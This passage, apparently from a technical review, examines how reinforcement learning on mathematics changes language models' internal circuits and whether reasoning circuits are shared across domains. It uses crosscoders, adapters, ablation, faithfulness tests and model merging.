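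The crosscoder also put some tool-related information outside the reserved features. When the researchers passed the base model's activity through the crosscoder, that model's score rose from 0% to 6.8%. It sometimes named the right tool in ordinary prose, but never in the required format. Some of the information for choosing a tool therefore seems to be in features common to both models, and the exact format in features specific to the trained model. The study covered only tool use, so it can't show whether mathematics or code uses the same common features.

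### Features that help on several tests

Shi and colleagues used crosscoders to study why training on mathematics can help with other subjects. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by GRPO, with rewards for correct final answers, and the other by imitating a larger model's correct solutions.

With both training methods, most features had an ownership score near 0.5. Imitation produced many features scoring above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly preserves the base model's features. However, the learning rate for imitation was 50 times higher, which could explain much of the difference. Their crosscoder also used a penalty on length, so some apparently new features may be artifacts of shrinkage.

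They then looked for the features behind the gains outside mathematics, using five question-answering tests in science, medicine and common sense. For each test, they took the problems that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. They measured how much more active each feature was at the last token in the trained model than in the base model, and kept the features whose average increase was at least 20% of the largest one. Only 50 features were on all five lists for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 16 for the larger one.

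To test these features, the researchers set them to zero in the trained model and to a fixed high value in the base model. The table gives the results for the smaller model. The last two columns are percentages of the selected problems, not of the whole test.

| Test | Accuracy on the whole test, before and after training | Trained model: correct answers lost with the features off | Base model: wrong answers corrected with the features amplified |
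|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 23.6% → 27.2% | 46.2% | 36.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1% → 50.5% | 43.9% | 36.0% |
| HeadQA | 31.7% → 32.7% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| SciQ | 78.5% → 89.5% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.0% → 39.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The same features also affected performance on two tests that the researchers had not used to choose them. With the features turned off, the trained model no longer solved 24.5% of the selected problems in LogiQA, a logic test, and 17.6% in PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

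The choice of problems exaggerates these effects. On the selected problems, the trained model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. Random guessing among four options would correct about a quarter of the base model's errors. Shi and colleagues report no control that changes an equal number of random features, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the model rather than from the particular features changed.

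Some of the selected problems may not reflect better reasoning. HeadQA accuracy rose by only one point, so training must have turned nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. In the larger model, CommonsenseQA accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.1%, yet the method still uses the problems that improved to identify the cause of generalisation. The smaller base model scored 20.1% on that test, about what guessing among five options would give, which suggests that it had trouble selecting an option more than that it lacked common sense.

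### Does the intersection show a shared circuit?

Taking the intersection guarantees that the final features are common to all five tests. If mathematics training strengthened 50 features that help on all five tests and 1,000 that each help on only one, the intersection would contain the same 50 features with or without the other 1,000. The intersection can therefore show that common features exist, but not how much of the improvement depends on them.

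The overlap between tests before the intersection is more informative. For some pairs of tests, more than 80% of the selected features matched. But all five tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers measured activity only at the last token, where features for picking an option are likely to be active. A better comparison would include proofs, programs and open-ended questions, and check whether the same features also become more active on questions that both models get right.

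All the specialists trained on mathematics, so the experiment also can't show whether training on code would have strengthened the same features. Shi and colleagues did not report how turning the features off affects performance on mathematics or code.

The result counts against the strictest version of the parallel-circuits hypothesis, in which mathematics training strengthens only features that mathematics uses, but it is compatible with the other two hypotheses. Shi and colleagues suggest that the base model already has the necessary circuitry but lacks a control signal to activate it. This resembles the domain-gated hypothesis, except that their signal is common to all the tests, while a domain gate must differ between domains.

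### Adapters that contain only the change

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, avoid the problem of deciding which model a feature belongs to. They keep the trained model's attention heads, put the base model's MLP blocks back in, and add a small network, the adapter, beside each block:

output = (output of the base model's MLP block) + (output of the adapter)

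The adapters are trained until the combined model closely matches the trained model's internal activity and next-token predictions. A sparsity penalty limits how many adapter features are active at once, so the adapters form a dictionary of the changes in MLP computation. Each feature describes part of the difference between the models, although the difference may be superficial, such as a slightly rescaled output.

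The researchers analysed the difference between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B using adapters in which an average of 1.4 features were active per token. Adding the adapters to a model that combined the trained attention with the base MLP blocks raised its average score on three mathematics tests and GPQA from 29.4% to 55.2%, and lengthened its answers from about 1,200 tokens to 7,200.

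A language model then sorted the adapter features by the text that activated them most. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, such as those for punctuation or common words. Another 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and 9% to behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or revisiting an assumption. The researchers removed each class in turn and had the model answer the test questions again.

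| Class removed | Share of features | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language | 48% | −2.7 | −2,240 |
| Domain-specific | 37% | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| Reasoning | 9% | −2.9 | −4,422 |

The reasoning features had by far the largest effect on length. The other two classes affected accuracy more relative to their effect on length, but the reasoning features' absolute effect on accuracy was at least as large. The differences of about one point are too small to rank the classes by their effect on accuracy.

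The 37% figure doesn't establish that the circuits are parallel, because a feature that responds to equations could simply help the model read notation. The text used to train the adapters was also 71% mathematics, 21% code and 8% science, so technical features were bound to be common. The four tests didn't include programming. To learn whether the domain features form separate circuits, an experimenter would have to remove only the mathematics features and compare the damage on mathematics and code.

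Hu and colleagues also traced what makes the model write "Wait". In one example, the model had correctly found that two number bases add up to 70, and "Wait" was the most likely next word. Of the few adapter features that contributed, some directly promoted words of hesitation, and others were active only on the formatting tokens around the prompt. None appeared to check the answer, although the base model's MLP blocks might have done so.

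Removing these two groups, about 2.5% of all adapter features, cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of answers. Accuracy fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025 but stayed the same on the other three tests, so the word "wait" is poor evidence that the model has checked anything.

The two groups depend on each other. Without the adapters, adding only the prompt features produced 0.2 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, and adding only the hesitation features produced 1.5. Adding both restored the full rate. The prompt features thus behave like a gate on hesitation, but this gate isn't domain-specific, because the formatting tokens are the same for mathematics and code.

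All these results come from a model that learned by imitation. DeepSeek trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1 and did not apply reinforcement learning to it. If imitation creates more new features than reinforcement learning does, as Shi and colleagues report, the proportions could be quite different in an RLVR specialist. Hu and colleagues also trained adapters for QwQ-32B, whose developers did use reinforcement learning, but did not classify its features.

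### Format first, reasoning later

Following a feature through training requires using the same dictionary at every checkpoint. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* trained one dictionary on activity from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics, then froze it and measured how active each feature was at 13 points over 600 training steps.

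Changes were gradual and largest in the late layers. The strengthened features were mostly active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the symbols that mark formulas, while features for the people, objects and units in a problem weakened. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

The researchers scored each answer both strictly, requiring the trained format, and leniently, accepting any format. When they added the strengthened directions to the base model, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share of answers in the right format rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, while lenient accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 33.3%, which is within the margin of error. Short training therefore mainly taught the model to use the right format for answers it could often already find.

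Longer training did raise lenient accuracy, to 40.8% after 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, compared with 30.0% for the base model in the same evaluation. Some of the gain in such models may still come from eliciting abilities the base model already had. In a separate comparison, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, the base model reached only 45.2% with the examples, while the trained model scored 61.4%.

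The study also found something closer to a domain-specific circuit. The researchers picked out a small set of features that were active in difficult mathematics and had been strengthened by training. Removing them from the trained model cut lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a set of format features changed accuracy by less than one point. The first set was also active on logic problems, but removing it left logic scores essentially unchanged. The researchers describe these features as important for arithmetic in these models, and "not as a universal reasoning circuit".

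This is good evidence that activity and use can differ, but weaker evidence for parallel circuits. The selection criteria favoured features that matter for mathematics, and nobody trained the model on logic to see which features that would strengthen. Similar removal experiments on larger models were inconclusive. The dictionary also left about half of the variance in activity unexplained, and a shared reasoning circuit could lie in that half.

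Holding the arithmetic features at a set level in the base model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points gained from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model. Whatever keeps them active in the trained model could be a gate, but the study didn't identify it.

### Stronger connections throughout the model

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared connections between components instead of features. They treated a model as a graph in which each attention or MLP block sends its output to later blocks. As in EAP-IG, they estimated the importance of each connection from a gradient:

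importance ≈ −(gradient of the loss at the receiving point) · (output sent)

The loss measured how little probability the model assigned to its own answer. The researchers used only problems that both versions of a model solved, with answers of similar length, so that differences in accuracy or length wouldn't distort the comparison.

In four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with GRPO or PPO generally made connections more intense and spread importance more evenly. For DeepSeekMath on the MATH problems, average intensity rose by between 4% and 19% at all four answer lengths. But on a set of college mathematics problems, it fell slightly at three of the four.

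One pair trained with DPO showed no consistent increase. The researchers attribute this to the training method, but each method was applied to a different model, so the model could also be the cause.

The broad strengthening fits all three hypotheses because all the problems were mathematical. Training could have made a widely used circuit more active, opened a mathematics gate or strengthened a separate mathematics circuit. An average over the whole graph also can't show whether code would use the connections that became stronger.

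### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares specialists from different domains in one dictionary. Shi and colleagues' three-model crosscoder covers a base model, an imitation-trained model and a reinforcement-trained model. An experimenter could replace the last two with a mathematics specialist and a code specialist, then add a logic specialist and a second run for each domain. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero checkpoints would be a convenient start because they include separate mathematics and code runs from one base model. The experimenter could also add a run for each domain that rewards only format, to find which features rise without any reward for correct answers.

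All the models should process the same text, with equal amounts from each domain. If each model processed its own answers instead, differences in the answers' length and style would look like differences in features. The crosscoder should use BatchTopK and, like any dictionary, be trained several times with different random seeds.

Direction lengths alone would not be enough. A crosscoder gives each feature a single length per model, but a gate might strengthen a feature on mathematics and leave it unchanged on code. The experimenter could adapt the check by Minder and colleagues, fitting β separately for each model and each domain's text:

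strengthening of a feature = (β in the specialist on this text) / (β in the base model on this text)

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for a reasoning feature that mathematics training strengthens by half on mathematics text. The numbers are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Mathematics specialist, mathematics text | Mathematics specialist, code text | Code specialist, code text |
|---|---|---|---|
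| Shared circuit | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Domain-gated, training opens the gates | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Parallel circuits | 1.5 | Feature barely active | Feature barely active, and others rise |

Under the domain-gated hypothesis, training could also strengthen the common machinery, which would produce the same values as a shared circuit wherever the gates are open. In that case, the experimenter could distinguish the two hypotheses only by changing a signal that differs between domains. Because dictionary size affects whether features merge or split, the experimenter should also repeat the analysis with a smaller and a larger dictionary.

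The experimenter should also list the strengthened features for each domain before intersecting the lists. They should then compare the overlap between domains with the overlap between two runs on the same domain, as with changed weights.

Finally, the experimenter would take the features that mathematics training strengthened, disable them in the code specialist, and measure its accuracy on all the code problems, not just those that training fixed. The shared-circuit hypothesis predicts that accuracy would fall much more than if the experimenter disabled an equal number of random features with similar activity. The parallel-circuits hypothesis predicts that it would fall by about the same amount in both cases.

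## Removing a circuit found in one domain and testing another

Ablation shows which parts of a model each domain depends on, which lists of changed weights or features cannot. The experimenter finds a circuit for mathematics and a circuit for code in the same model, using the same attribution method. They remove the mathematics circuit, score the model on both domains, restore the circuit, and do the same with the code circuit. As a control, they also remove random sets with the same number and type of parts, preferably from the same layers. For each circuit and each domain,

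excess damage = (points lost without the circuit) − (average points lost without a random set)

### Single and double dissociation

If removing the mathematics circuit harms mathematics but not code, the result is a single dissociation. The term comes from research on brain injuries. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a study of patients who had severe trouble with grammar but could still do arithmetic with nested operations.

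A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate circuits because one domain may be more sensitive to damage. Suppose mathematics problems take 30 steps and code problems take five, and both rely on the same circuit, which gets each step right 99% of the time. If partial damage lowers that rate to 95%, the mathematics score falls from 74% to 21%, but the code score falls only from 95% to 77%.

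In a double dissociation, removing the mathematics circuit mainly harms performance on mathematics, and removing the code circuit mainly harms performance on code. A difference in fragility alone can't explain this pattern, since mathematics would have to be both more and less fragile than code.

The toy model shows what each hypothesis predicts. A domain scores 20 + 40 × gate × strength, and both domains start at 40.

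| What the experimenter removes | Mathematics score | Code score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 |
| Shared circuit | 20 | 20 |
| Domain-gated: the common machinery | 20 | 20 |
| Domain-gated: the mathematics gate | 20 | 40 |
| Parallel circuits: the mathematics circuit | 20 | 40 |

Removing common machinery lowers both scores to 20, whether or not gates control it. Damage to both domains is therefore evidence against parallel circuits, but it can't show whether the machinery is gated. Damage to one domain is also ambiguous, because removing a gate has the same effect as removing a separate circuit. Even with a double dissociation, the experimenter may have found two gates on one circuit. To rule this out, they should check that the mathematics circuit can do the mathematics without the rest of the model, which a gate alone couldn't do.

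The choice between zero and mean ablation matters especially for gates. Zero ablation closes a gate by setting its signal to zero. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average, so if the gate stays at 0.5 throughout every mathematics problem, averaging over those problems leaves it at 0.5 and does no damage. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) discusses a drawback of zero ablation: it can push activity outside the model's normal range and break the model even when the removed part is unimportant. An experimenter should try both methods. Damage that appears only with zero ablation could come from removing a constant signal, such as an open gate, or from disrupting the model in general.

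### Bottlenecks and backups

Some parts of a model are bottlenecks that almost every task needs, so the drop in scores after removing them can be mistaken for evidence of a shared reasoning circuit. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed 5 to 10 attention heads from the circuit that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model used for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. The model's scores on three mathematics tests and a science test all fell to zero. The heads probably do something that any long answer requires. The control described earlier for active neurons, copying a finished solution, also helps detect bottlenecks, because a model that can't copy after the removal has lost more than reasoning.

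A control needs more than a few randomly chosen heads. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), removing one selected head reduced accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 60.4% to 2.6% in one model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in another. But in the second model, removing one of three random early-layer heads also lowered accuracy by 45.4 points, while removing either of the other two had almost no effect. The paper draws no conclusion from this test and recommends testing 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers, along with a check on answer format.

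Models also differ in how much accuracy they lose when random heads are removed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used mean ablation on heads with different roles in logic problems. In Qwen3, removing these heads lowered accuracy well below the random control. In Mistral, removing random heads also caused a sharp drop, so the same experiment gives much weaker evidence about which heads do the reasoning.

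The opposite error can occur when other parts of the model take over the work of a removed part, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the domain doesn't use it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) tested "receiver heads", which concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences, in a model with 1,920 heads. Removing 128 of them made no significant difference on mathematics problems, and removing 256 caused only a small drop. Only the removal of 512 showed that receiver heads mattered more than other heads. Accuracy was then 28%, compared with 37% after the removal of 512 other heads.

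Backups may also explain a result in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, which used artificial logic puzzles to find heads for three decisions: which fact to use, when to stop adding facts and which rule to apply. Removing all three groups, about 3% of heads, reduced the accuracy of reasoning steps on the puzzles almost to zero. Scores on two established logic tests also collapsed. Removing random heads from the same layers did far less damage. The models still wrote their answers in a valid format, so formatting errors alone don't explain the lower scores.

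Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less, but not negligibly. In Qwen3-8B and phi-4, removing the heads for one decision affected MMLU about as little as removing random heads, while removing all three groups did more damage. The researchers suggest that heads reading the prompt for one decision can stand in for those serving another. Some of the MMLU damage may also come from zero ablation itself. The result is at most a single dissociation, since they did not also remove an MMLU circuit and test logic.

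Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, show how to test a circuit on a new kind of problem without searching for it again. They gave Pythia-410M, a small model, prompts containing different numbers of two symbols and selected eight heads that carried the effect of the counts. They then removed those heads while the model read 16 ordinary sentences and judged which of two claims had more support. Removing the heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, while removing random sets matched by size and layer lowered it by 0.8. A new search on the second task could find different heads, so it would not test whether the first set works there.

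### Separating the gain from the base ability

If removing a circuit harms a trained model, the circuit may simply support abilities that the base model already had. The experimenter therefore has to remove the same parts from both models and compare the losses:

damage to the gain = (trained model's score − its score without the parts) − (base model's score − its score without the parts)

This is a difference-in-differences. Suppose removing a few heads costs a mathematics specialist 12 points on mathematics and costs its base model 4. Then 8 points of the damage concern what training added. The results on code help to distinguish the hypotheses:

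- If the specialist loses 9 points on code and the base model 4, training strengthened something that code also uses.
- If both lose 4 points, code needs these heads but training didn't make them more useful for code. This would fit a mathematics gate that training opened.
- If neither loses anything, the result favours parallel circuits, provided that backups are not hiding the damage.

Shi and colleagues turned features off only in the trained model, so their results can't support this calculation. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) removed the same heads from a base model and two trained ones. The researchers first zeroed each of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text of 50 olympiad-style problems and 50 one-step sums. They scored each head by the damage on the olympiad-style problems minus half the damage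 on the sums. They selected 46 heads and excluded one bottleneck in the first layer, whose removal did extreme damage on both sets.

Removing the 46 heads lowered the base model's GSM8K score from 81.2% to 0.2%, a loss of 81.0 points. Two models trained with GRPO on different sets of mathematics problems lost 86.0 and 84.2 points, 5.0 and 3.2 points more than the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that training used a pathway already present in the base model.

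The base model clearly needed these heads, but the result is weak evidence about whether training strengthened them. If an ablation reduces both models to zero, the formula always returns the whole gain from training, whichever parts of the model produced it. That gain was only a few points here, so the trained models could not have lost much more than the base model. The ablation also left 73% to 88% of answers unreadable. A smaller ablation that leaves both models well above zero would be more informative.

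The random controls are also discouraging. Removing the 46 heads eliminated one trained model's lead over the other on three tests. But on two of those tests, two of the six random sets of heads reduced the lead even more when removed.

### Heads that appear or disappear during training

The formula requires removing the same parts from both models, but the circuit itself may change during training. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared circuits for chemistry questions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a version fine-tuned on science questions, and a version that then received reinforcement learning. They searched for each circuit by learning a number between 0 and 1 for every attention head, called a mask value, which measures how much the head's activity helps switch the model's answer. A head counts as vulnerable if

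mask value after fine-tuning < mask value after reinforcement learning − δ

where δ is a chosen margin. The base circuit contained 297 heads. The fine-tuned model's circuit retained 52% of them and the reinforcement-trained model's about 68%. These figures need a correction for chance because the circuits are so large. The fine-tuned circuit contained 46% of all heads and the reinforcement-trained one 51%, so random sets of those sizes would retain 46% and 51% of the base circuit. Retention therefore exceeded chance by about 6 points after fine-tuning and 17 after reinforcement learning.

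The difference still favours reinforcement learning, but its cause is unclear. The reinforcement-trained model started from the fine-tuned one, so either reinforcement learning brought back heads that fine-tuning had dropped, or the search gives variable results. Repeating the search on one unchanged model would show how much the circuits it finds vary. For a difference-in-differences, an experimenter could remove the base model's circuit from both models, then repeat the test with the trained model's circuit.

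Park and colleagues studied "emergent" heads, which belong to the circuit after training but not before. A head's appearance in the new circuit was a poor guide to its importance. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was trained to imitate a larger one, zeroing a few emergent heads lowered the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from 66.2% to 59.0%. Zeroing heads found only in the base model's circuit lowered it to 53.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a gain of four problems out of 30, and slightly lowered the AMC score.

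During GRPO, the number of emergent heads in another model rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training adds heads and keeps only those that help. A simpler possibility is that many heads lie close to the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit, so small changes move them across it.

Their results also show why one test is not enough to represent a domain. When they halved the activity, in the starting model, of heads that had emerged early in GRPO training, the model's AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, but its MATH score rose from 56% to 63% and its AMC score also rose. If these changes are reliable, an ablation that lowers the score on a mathematics test but not on a test from another domain may not reveal a difference between the domains, because it could affect two mathematics tests just as differently.

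### Keeping one circuit and running another task

The reverse experiment keeps one circuit working and disrupts the rest of the model. In the version that Hanna and colleagues use, the model works on a normal problem, but every connection outside the circuit carries activity from an altered problem with a different answer. The score is usually how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one:

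faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score on the altered problem) / (score on the normal problem − score on the altered problem)

To measure cross-task faithfulness, the experimenter keeps the connections found for one task and runs another task through them. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit is enough to reproduce the model's normal behaviour, and 0 means it contributes nothing.

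Hanna and colleagues found that the overlap between two circuits can be a misleading guide to whether one will work on the other's task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" followed by "gems") had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 in their attention heads and MLP blocks. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), so overlap is hardest to interpret when it is moderate. The category circuit was also much larger than the others, which probably helped it work on several tasks.

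Combining removal with this test could help detect a gate. The table shows the toy model's code scores, assuming that the mathematics circuit contains everything the model needs for mathematics apart from any gate.

| Hypothesis | Remove the mathematics circuit | Keep only that circuit, other activity from an altered code problem | Keep only that circuit, other activity from ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
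| Shared circuit | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Domain-gated | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Parallel circuits | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The standard method, in the middle column, can't detect a gate that responds only to the domain, because an altered code problem is still code and keeps the code gate open. Attribution methods such as EAP-IG miss it too, since the signal that marks a problem as code is the same in the original and altered versions. Substituting activity from ordinary prose would close the gate, but it would also disrupt the parts that read programs. A low score in the last column is therefore only a reason to look for a gate.

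### Arithmetic and grammar in five models

Kisako and colleagues measured cross-task faithfulness on ten tasks in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used EAP-IG with 500 pairs of problems per task and kept the top 2.5% of connections as the circuit. The tasks included working out 2 * 1 + 3, writing it in words without calculating it, and choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". There were also two parsing tasks, one to identify the first term to calculate in an expression and the other to identify the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence.

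The table shows faithfulness in Qwen3-8B for five of the tasks. A circuit may not score 1 even on its own task, so the baseline for each value is the score of the task's own circuit in the same column.

| Circuit kept | Arithmetic | Writing in words | Parsing expressions | Parsing sentences | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Writing in words | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
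| Parsing expressions | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. The arithmetic circuit was almost useless for verb agreement and sentence parsing, but it scored 0.53 on arithmetic written in words, close to the 0.57 scored by that task's own circuit. The difference between digits and words therefore doesn't fully explain the separation. The two parsing circuits also worked poorly on each other's tasks, although both tasks require the model to work out a nested structure.

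The separation was less clear in the other direction. The verb-agreement circuit scored 0.24 on arithmetic, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score. The circuit for writing expressions in words scored 0.48, or 80%, even though its task requires no calculation. Some of this transfer probably comes from reading numbers and producing an answer. When the researchers used the smallest circuit for each task that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on that task, the circuits for converting between words and symbols worked less well on other tasks.

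The boundary between domains also varied by model. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for turning words into a formula scored 1.14 on sentence parsing, close to the sentence-parsing circuit's 1.26. The main tests scored only the first token of each answer. When the researchers scored whole answers in Qwen3-8B, most linguistic circuits did worse at parsing expressions, so the first-token scores probably overstated how well those circuits transferred to that task.

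This is good evidence that a model can have partly separate circuits for different skills, but arithmetic and grammar are further apart than mathematics and code. The researchers also didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning. An experimenter could run the same tests on a mathematics specialist, a code specialist and their common base model, using problems that require several steps of reasoning. Adding tasks that only require reading equations or programs would help distinguish shared reasoning from shared input processing.

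## Merging and transplanting checkpoints trained on different domains

An experimenter can add the weight changes from one domain's training to a model trained on another. Adding the changes from mathematics training should make a code specialist better at programming if the two domains share a circuit, but should make little difference if each domain has its own.

### How merging methods combine updates

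The simplest method is task arithmetic, the λ-scaled sum of task vectors described earlier. With one task vector and λ = 1, it recreates the specialist. Experimenters usually choose a smaller λ when combining several vectors, because the sum of the full updates can move the weights further from the base model than any single training run did.

Wu and colleagues used λ = 0.6 to merge their five specialists. When they raised λ from 0.3 to 1 for Qwen3-8B, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 7,300. The share of answers containing long written reasoning rose from almost none to about 66%, even though they ran the model in a mode that suppresses it. A merged model can therefore improve in several domains because the combined updates switched on a way of reasoning it already had, whichever circuits the domains use.

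Two other methods treat each weight separately. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) describes one of them, TIES, which keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, adds up the remaining changes to each weight to find the sign of the total, and averages the changes that have this sign.

In *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) designed RAM to merge specialist models trained with reinforcement learning, which can change many more weights in one model than in another. RAM averages the changes to a weight if training changed it in two or more specialists, and keeps the change in full if training changed it in only one. A variant called RAM+ also multiplies these unshared changes by up to 1.2, to compensate for how much averaging reduces the shared ones.

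The table applies the methods to four weights with invented changes. TIES keeps the three largest changes in each vector here.

| Weight | Mathematics change | Code change | Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | Plain average | TIES | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | −5 | −2 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Only task arithmetic with λ = 1 adds both updates in full. This matters most for the first weight, which both kinds of training increased. If that weight belongs to a shared circuit, the two increases should add up, but TIES and RAM average them. These methods are designed to produce a good general model, and they can hide the effect an experimenter is looking for.

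### Four models, two numbers

The cleanest design uses four models: the base, the base plus the mathematics vector, the base plus the code vector, and the base plus both. The experimenter scores all four on code and calculates two numbers:

effect of the mathematics vector alone = (base + mathematics) − base

interaction = (base + both) − (base + mathematics) − (base + code) + base

The interaction is positive if the mathematics vector helps code more when the code vector is also present, and negative if it helps less.

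In the toy model, a domain's score is 20 + 40 × gate × strength. Suppose each vector raises the common strength by 0.5 if the circuit is shared, or the strength of its own domain's circuit by 0.5 if the circuits are parallel. In the gated case, suppose the code gate starts at 0.1, the mathematics vector raises the common strength by 0.5, and the code vector raises the code gate to 0.5.

| Hypothesis | Base | + mathematics | + code | + both | Effect of mathematics alone | Interaction |
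|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared circuit | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | +10 | 0 |
| Domain-gated | 24 | 26 | 40 | 50 | +2 | +8 |
| Parallel circuits | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the gated case, the mathematics vector has almost no effect on code performance until the code vector opens the gate. Researchers can therefore use this design to detect a gate without first locating it in the model.

Gating doesn't always produce an interaction, so a zero interaction doesn't rule it out. If each training run had only opened its own domain's gate, code would score 40, 40, 50 and 50, as with parallel circuits. If the gates were already open and both runs strengthened the common machinery, the scores would match those of a shared circuit.

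A positive interaction can also arise without a gate. Suppose a programming problem requires the model to work out a formula and then write it as code. If separate circuits handle the two steps and each succeeds half the time, the model solves 25% of such problems. Suppose the mathematics vector raises the first success rate to 70% and the code vector raises the second to 70%. Adding either vector alone raises the score to 35%, and adding both raises it to 49%, so the interaction is +4 percentage points (49 − 35 − 35 + 25). Testing on programming problems that need no mathematics would reduce this effect.

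### Ceilings and halved updates

The interaction is a difference between differences, so anything that compresses the scores distorts it. If no model could score above 55 on the code test, the shared circuit would give scores of 40, 50, 50 and 55, and the interaction would be −5, which looks like a conflict between domains. The experimenter should choose a test on which all four models score well away from 0% and 100%, and repeat the calculation with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretch differences near both ends of the scale. If the interaction changes sign between the two scales, it is weak evidence for any hypothesis.

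Averaging causes a larger error, because the average of two task vectors contains only half of each. In the toy model, this lowers the merged score from 60 to 50 with a shared circuit, from 50 to 35 with a gated one, and from 50 to 45 with parallel circuits. Comparing the averaged model with full-strength specialists gives interactions of −10, −7 and −5, so all three hypotheses seem to predict conflict.

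Halving the updates in the two single-vector models as well fixes this. The interaction is then 0 again for shared and parallel circuits. For the gated circuit it is +2, a quarter of the original +8, because the changes to the gate and the strength are both half as large. Even a correctly designed test is therefore much less sensitive to gates when it uses half-strength updates.

Averaging many models severely dilutes their gains. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the average of five specialists kept only 11% of the instruction-following specialist's gain on IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions. Wu and colleagues found the same figure for an average of five in their 4-billion-parameter model. A small gain after averaging is therefore weak evidence that the domains conflict.

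### What the four scores look like in real models

*To Mix or To Merge* reports all four scores for several pairs of domains, with TIES as the merging method. The first score in each row is from the fine-tuned model that all the specialists started from. The interactions below were calculated from the reported scores before any rounding.

| Test | Partner domain | Start | Partner's vector only | Test domain's vector only | Both | Effect of partner alone | Interaction |
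|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | Mathematics | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 60.4 | +3.7 | −8.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | Mathematics | 52.0 | 54.6 | 58.9 | 57.2 | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 56.0 | 61.6 | 77.7 | 80.3 | +5.6 | −2.9 |
| BFCL (tool use) | Mathematics | 50.1 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 61.5 | +0.3 | +2.1 |
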